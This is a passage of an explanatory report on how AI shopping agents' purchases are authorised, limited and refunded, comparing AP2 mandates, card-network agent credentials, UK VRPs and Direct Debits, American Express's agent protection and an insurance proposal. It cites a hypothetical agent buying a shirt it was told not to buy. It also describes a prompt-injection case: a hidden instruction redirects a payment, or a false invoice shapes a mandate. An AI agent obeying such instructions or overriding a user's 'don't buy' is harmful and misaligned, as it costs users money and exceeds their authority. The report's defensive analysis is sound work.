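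A user who is available approves the finished cart. A user who will be away signs a set of limits, and the agent fills in the details later. A sample purchase in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses the second method for a pair of sneakers, with permission for one product from one store, for up to $200, within one hour. It works like this:

1. The agent drafts the two mandates with these limits. It includes its own public key, so that no other agent can use them.
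2. An ordinary program, with no language model, shows the user the terms. The user confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the program signs.
3. The agent puts the sneakers in a cart, and the store signs the cart at a price of $199.
4. The agent signs a final version of each mandate for that exact cart. It sends the payment mandate to the company that holds the user's card details, such as a digital wallet. That company checks the signatures, amount and payee, then releases a payment token for this purchase.
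5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the store. The store checks the product and quantity, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart.
6. The store and the processor return signed receipts.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker and require checks by ordinary code. If a user has signed a mandate to pay a plumber $180 and a hidden instruction then tells the agent to send $480 to someone else, the wallet should refuse. But if the agent reads a false invoice before it drafts the mandate, the user may sign the attacker's terms. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) also points out that valid signatures do not make the information behind a mandate trustworthy. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports 14 flaws in Google's sample code and traces three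 of them to gaps in the specification, including unenforced limits on payees.

AP2 also protects only purchases from stores that ask for mandates. An agent can bypass it at an ordinary online store where the user's card is saved, like the one where Operator bought the eggs.

#### What remains for a dispute

After the sale, the store has the checkout mandate and its receipt, the payment companies have the payment mandate and its receipt, and the agent's developer may have all four. A code calculated from the store's signed cart links these documents. A card network could use them to compare the product the user approved with the one the store sold.

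The payment companies' documents show the amount and the store but not the goods. To investigate a wrong item, the network has to get the checkout mandate from the store or the agent's developer, and AP2 has no automatic way to request it. AP2 also doesn't specify how long companies must keep the documents or how to use them to settle a dispute.

The signature that records a user's consent may not come from the user. In one version of AP2, the user signs with a credential issued by an outside company. In another, the agent's developer signs after obtaining the user's consent, so the proof of consent comes from a company that may be partly to blame if the agent makes a mistake.

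### The card networks' agent credentials

Card networks are building similar checks into card payments. The Paypers describes American Express's version, a kit for developers. The developer registers its agent, the customer enrolls a card, and American Express records what the customer intends to buy. The agent then pays with a token instead of the card number, so American Express should be able to cut off one agent without replacing the customer's card.

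*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as closer to AP2. The user signs the limits, and the agent later signs one record for the payment network and another for the store. Each record shows only what the company receiving it needs to check.

A customer's agent, bank and store may each support a different system. EMVCo, the card payments standards body, is developing a common way for companies to look up what a consumer authorized (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International are also working to make their agent protocols compatible (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026).

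### Two British arrangements that predate agents

The UK already has a form of standing authority that limits payments in advance and another that guarantees refunds afterward.

With a variable recurring payment (VRP), the customer approves a mandate that sets the maximum amounts and frequency, and payments within those limits need no further approval, according to *VRP integration checklist*, a developer guide from the payment company TrueLayer. A mandate might allow a grocer to take up to £60 per payment and £100 per week. The customer's bank checks each payment against the limits, so the grocer cannot take more, even if its software is faulty. The customer can cancel the mandate through the bank. But the money usually moves within seconds, and VRPs lack the refund guarantee that covers Direct Debits.

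A Direct Debit resembles a recurring ACH debit in that the company pulls the money from the customer's account. Under the Direct Debit Guarantee's long-standing terms, the company must give notice before it changes the amount or date, and the customer can cancel through the bank at any time. If the company or the bank makes an error in a payment, the customer's own bank must refund it immediately and in full. The bank can then recover the money from the company.

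Direct Debit customers are much better protected than ACI's borrowers, who had to complain to companies that could not explain the error, because they get their money back before anyone works out whose software failed. But the Guarantee covers errors in collecting money, not disputes over what the customer bought. If a grocer correctly collects £80 for an order that an agent got wrong, the bank owes no refund under the Guarantee.

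### "Groceries, up to $100 a week"

AP2 has no standard way to limit a mandate to a category such as groceries. The user can instead name a grocery store, which lets the agent buy anything the store sells, or list acceptable products and quantities. The cart must match such a list exactly, so the agent could not leave out apples that had sold out.

The weekly limit is also hard to express in AP2, because the budget in its *Payment Mandate* is a running total that does not restart each week. A user who set a budget of $5,200 for the year, with no limit on frequency, could lose all of it in the first week. The closest match is a $100 limit per payment with a weekly frequency, which allows one order a week. If the agent spends $60 on Monday, it cannot buy $15 of milk and bread on Thursday. A VRP with a weekly limit would allow both orders.

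The table assumes that the AP2 mandate names a store but no products, and that the UK limits are £100 a week.

| Mistake | AP2 mandate | VRP | Direct Debit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpriced item, with the order still under 100 | Passes | Passes | Passes, with no refund from the bank |
| Wrong item | Passes, unless the user lists products | Passes | Passes, with no refund from the bank |
| Duplicate order in the same week | Stopped, if the payment company tracks earlier orders | Stopped only if the two orders exceed £100 together | Bank refunds a second collection for one order, but not a second order by the agent |
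| Purchase after the user changes their mind | Passes until the mandate expires, unless the agent's app deletes it | Stopped if the user has cancelled at the bank | Bank refunds a debit taken after the user cancelled |

None of the designs can detect that a $14 jar of sauce costs $7 elsewhere. Like a capped token approval, a spending limit restricts the size of a loss but doesn't prevent bad purchases. With a limit of $100 a week, an agent could still waste $5,200 a year without breaking a rule.

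AP2 handles duplicate orders better than the other mistakes, but only if someone keeps track of past orders. Farigate, whose software checks agents' mandates, records AP2's budget and frequency limits but does not yet enforce them. A second order could therefore pass its check even if the user had signed a weekly limit. Under AP2, agents are also not supposed to sign for overlapping orders, and payment companies may reject such orders but don't have to.

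Changes of mind are harder to handle. AP2 recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which works well for buying sneakers but not for a grocery order that should run all year. It also recommends that the agent's app let users manage active mandates, but its checks for stores and payment companies do not cover whether the user has withdrawn permission. A user who tells the agent to stop therefore depends on the agent or its app to comply, whereas a bank can block a cancelled VRP whatever the agent does.

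### Vague requests, unread prompts and separate records

Many requests cannot be written as a precise set of limits. AP2's documentation gives the example of asking for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. A mandate can specify the number and the price, but AP2 has no standard limit for "near". Developers can define new kinds of limit, but a company that does not recognize one must refuse the purchase. A store that is unsure what the user wants can also ask them to approve the final cart. Refusing and asking are both safe, but an agent saves less work the more often it has to ask.

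Approval also protects people only if they read what they approve. Someone who approves a grocery cart every week will probably stop checking the items, because nearly every cart is correct. AP2's signed screen prevents an agent from displaying one price and submitting another. But the screen may belong to the agent's developer, who could design it to encourage quick approval, as Dave allegedly did with its tip button. Asking for approval less often would probably work better, for instance only when the agent uses a new store or places an order twice the usual size.

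Even accurate records may not settle a dispute. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using account access the user approved weeks earlier. The store has a valid order, the payment service has the charge, and the developer has the instruction, but nothing links the charge to the instruction. Luitel suggests putting the same task reference in every company's records and having the store check the user's limits before it completes a sale.

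The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. But as Luitel points out, it would not expressly require evidence that connects the different companies' systems. AP2's linked mandates provide part of that evidence where every company uses them.

Good records also do not decide who pays. Under Regulation E, the bank may owe nothing even if the agent broke a signed limit.

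### American Express's promise to cover agents' errors

American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection in April 2026, though PYMNTS's *American Express to Back Purchases Made by Customers’ AI Agents* described it as a future benefit. Luke Gebb of American Express told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that nobody had figured out how to handle a purchase in which the agent made an error but the customer and the merchant did not.

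The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* limit the protection to US credit cards and registered agents. The agent must have sent American Express a customer-authenticated statement of what the customer wanted, and the purchase must have deviated from that statement. The customer must first try to return the goods, where possible. The protection covers the full price and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error.

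For the $400 office chair, American Express would presumably cover the $60 restocking fee if the statement included the $150 limit. If the statement said only "an office chair", the customer might have no claim. In the grocery example, the overpriced sauce would probably not qualify, and the wrong item would qualify only if the statement was specific enough to show the mistake. The refund promise has the same weakness as a spending limit, because both depend on how precisely someone recorded the request.

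Asked about the cost of the refund guarantee, Gebb told Fortune (2026) that agents will improve and that confident customers will make more purchases on the network. The guarantee also gives American Express a reason to remove agents that make many mistakes, whereas payday lenders had no such reason to stop retrying debits.

### Escrow, collateral and insurance

Hua and colleagues propose a broader system, the Agentic Risk Standard, which could work alongside AP2 or Verifiable Intent. Those two establish whether the user authorized a transaction, while the standard sets out who pays if it goes wrong.

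For a task such as writing a report, the user risks only the agent's fee. A third party holds the fee in escrow until an evaluator confirms that the agent has done the work. For a task such as exchanging currency, the agent needs the user's money before anyone can check the result. An underwriter can insure the user for a premium and require the agent's company to post collateral, which the company may lose if the agent fails. A user who declines the cover can go ahead at their own risk.

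In the version Hua and colleagues tested, the premium is p × (1 − c) × M × (1 + λ). p is the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure, M is the amount at risk, c is the share of M that collateral covers, and λ is the underwriter's margin for costs and profit. The collateral share rises with the estimated risk. For a $1,000 job with a 10 percent chance of failure, one of the tested schedules sets the collateral at about $269. With a 20 percent margin, the premium is about $88. If the agent loses the whole $1,000, the user gets $269 from the collateral and $731 from the underwriter.

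The researchers simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure chance of 15 percent, which they did not base on real agents. When the underwriter charged no margin, users chose cover for 45 percent of jobs and their average loss fell by 61 percent, but the underwriter ended up $1,412 in debt. With a 100 percent margin, users chose cover for only 13 percent of jobs and their average loss fell by 24 percent. The underwriter stayed solvent at every tested margin of 10 percent or more. Requiring collateral prevented roughly 15 to 20 percent of failures, because some companies refused to post it and users then cancelled the job.

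These results make the insurance look somewhat better for users than it was, because the loss figures leave out the premiums users paid. The underwriter's debt is also weak evidence that a margin is necessary. The debt was about 0.25 percent of the roughly $560,000 at risk, and bad luck could explain a gap that small in a simulation of this size.

The simulation is more convincing about the danger of misjudging risk. An underwriter that missed every risk charged nothing for its cover, attracted many users and lost more than $67,000. Hua and colleagues consider estimating risk the main obstacle to their proposal, and insurers have few public cases of agents misspending money on which to base their estimates.

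Someone also has to decide whether the agent failed, which is a problem for small purchases. Investigating the $14 jar of sauce could easily cost more than refunding it.
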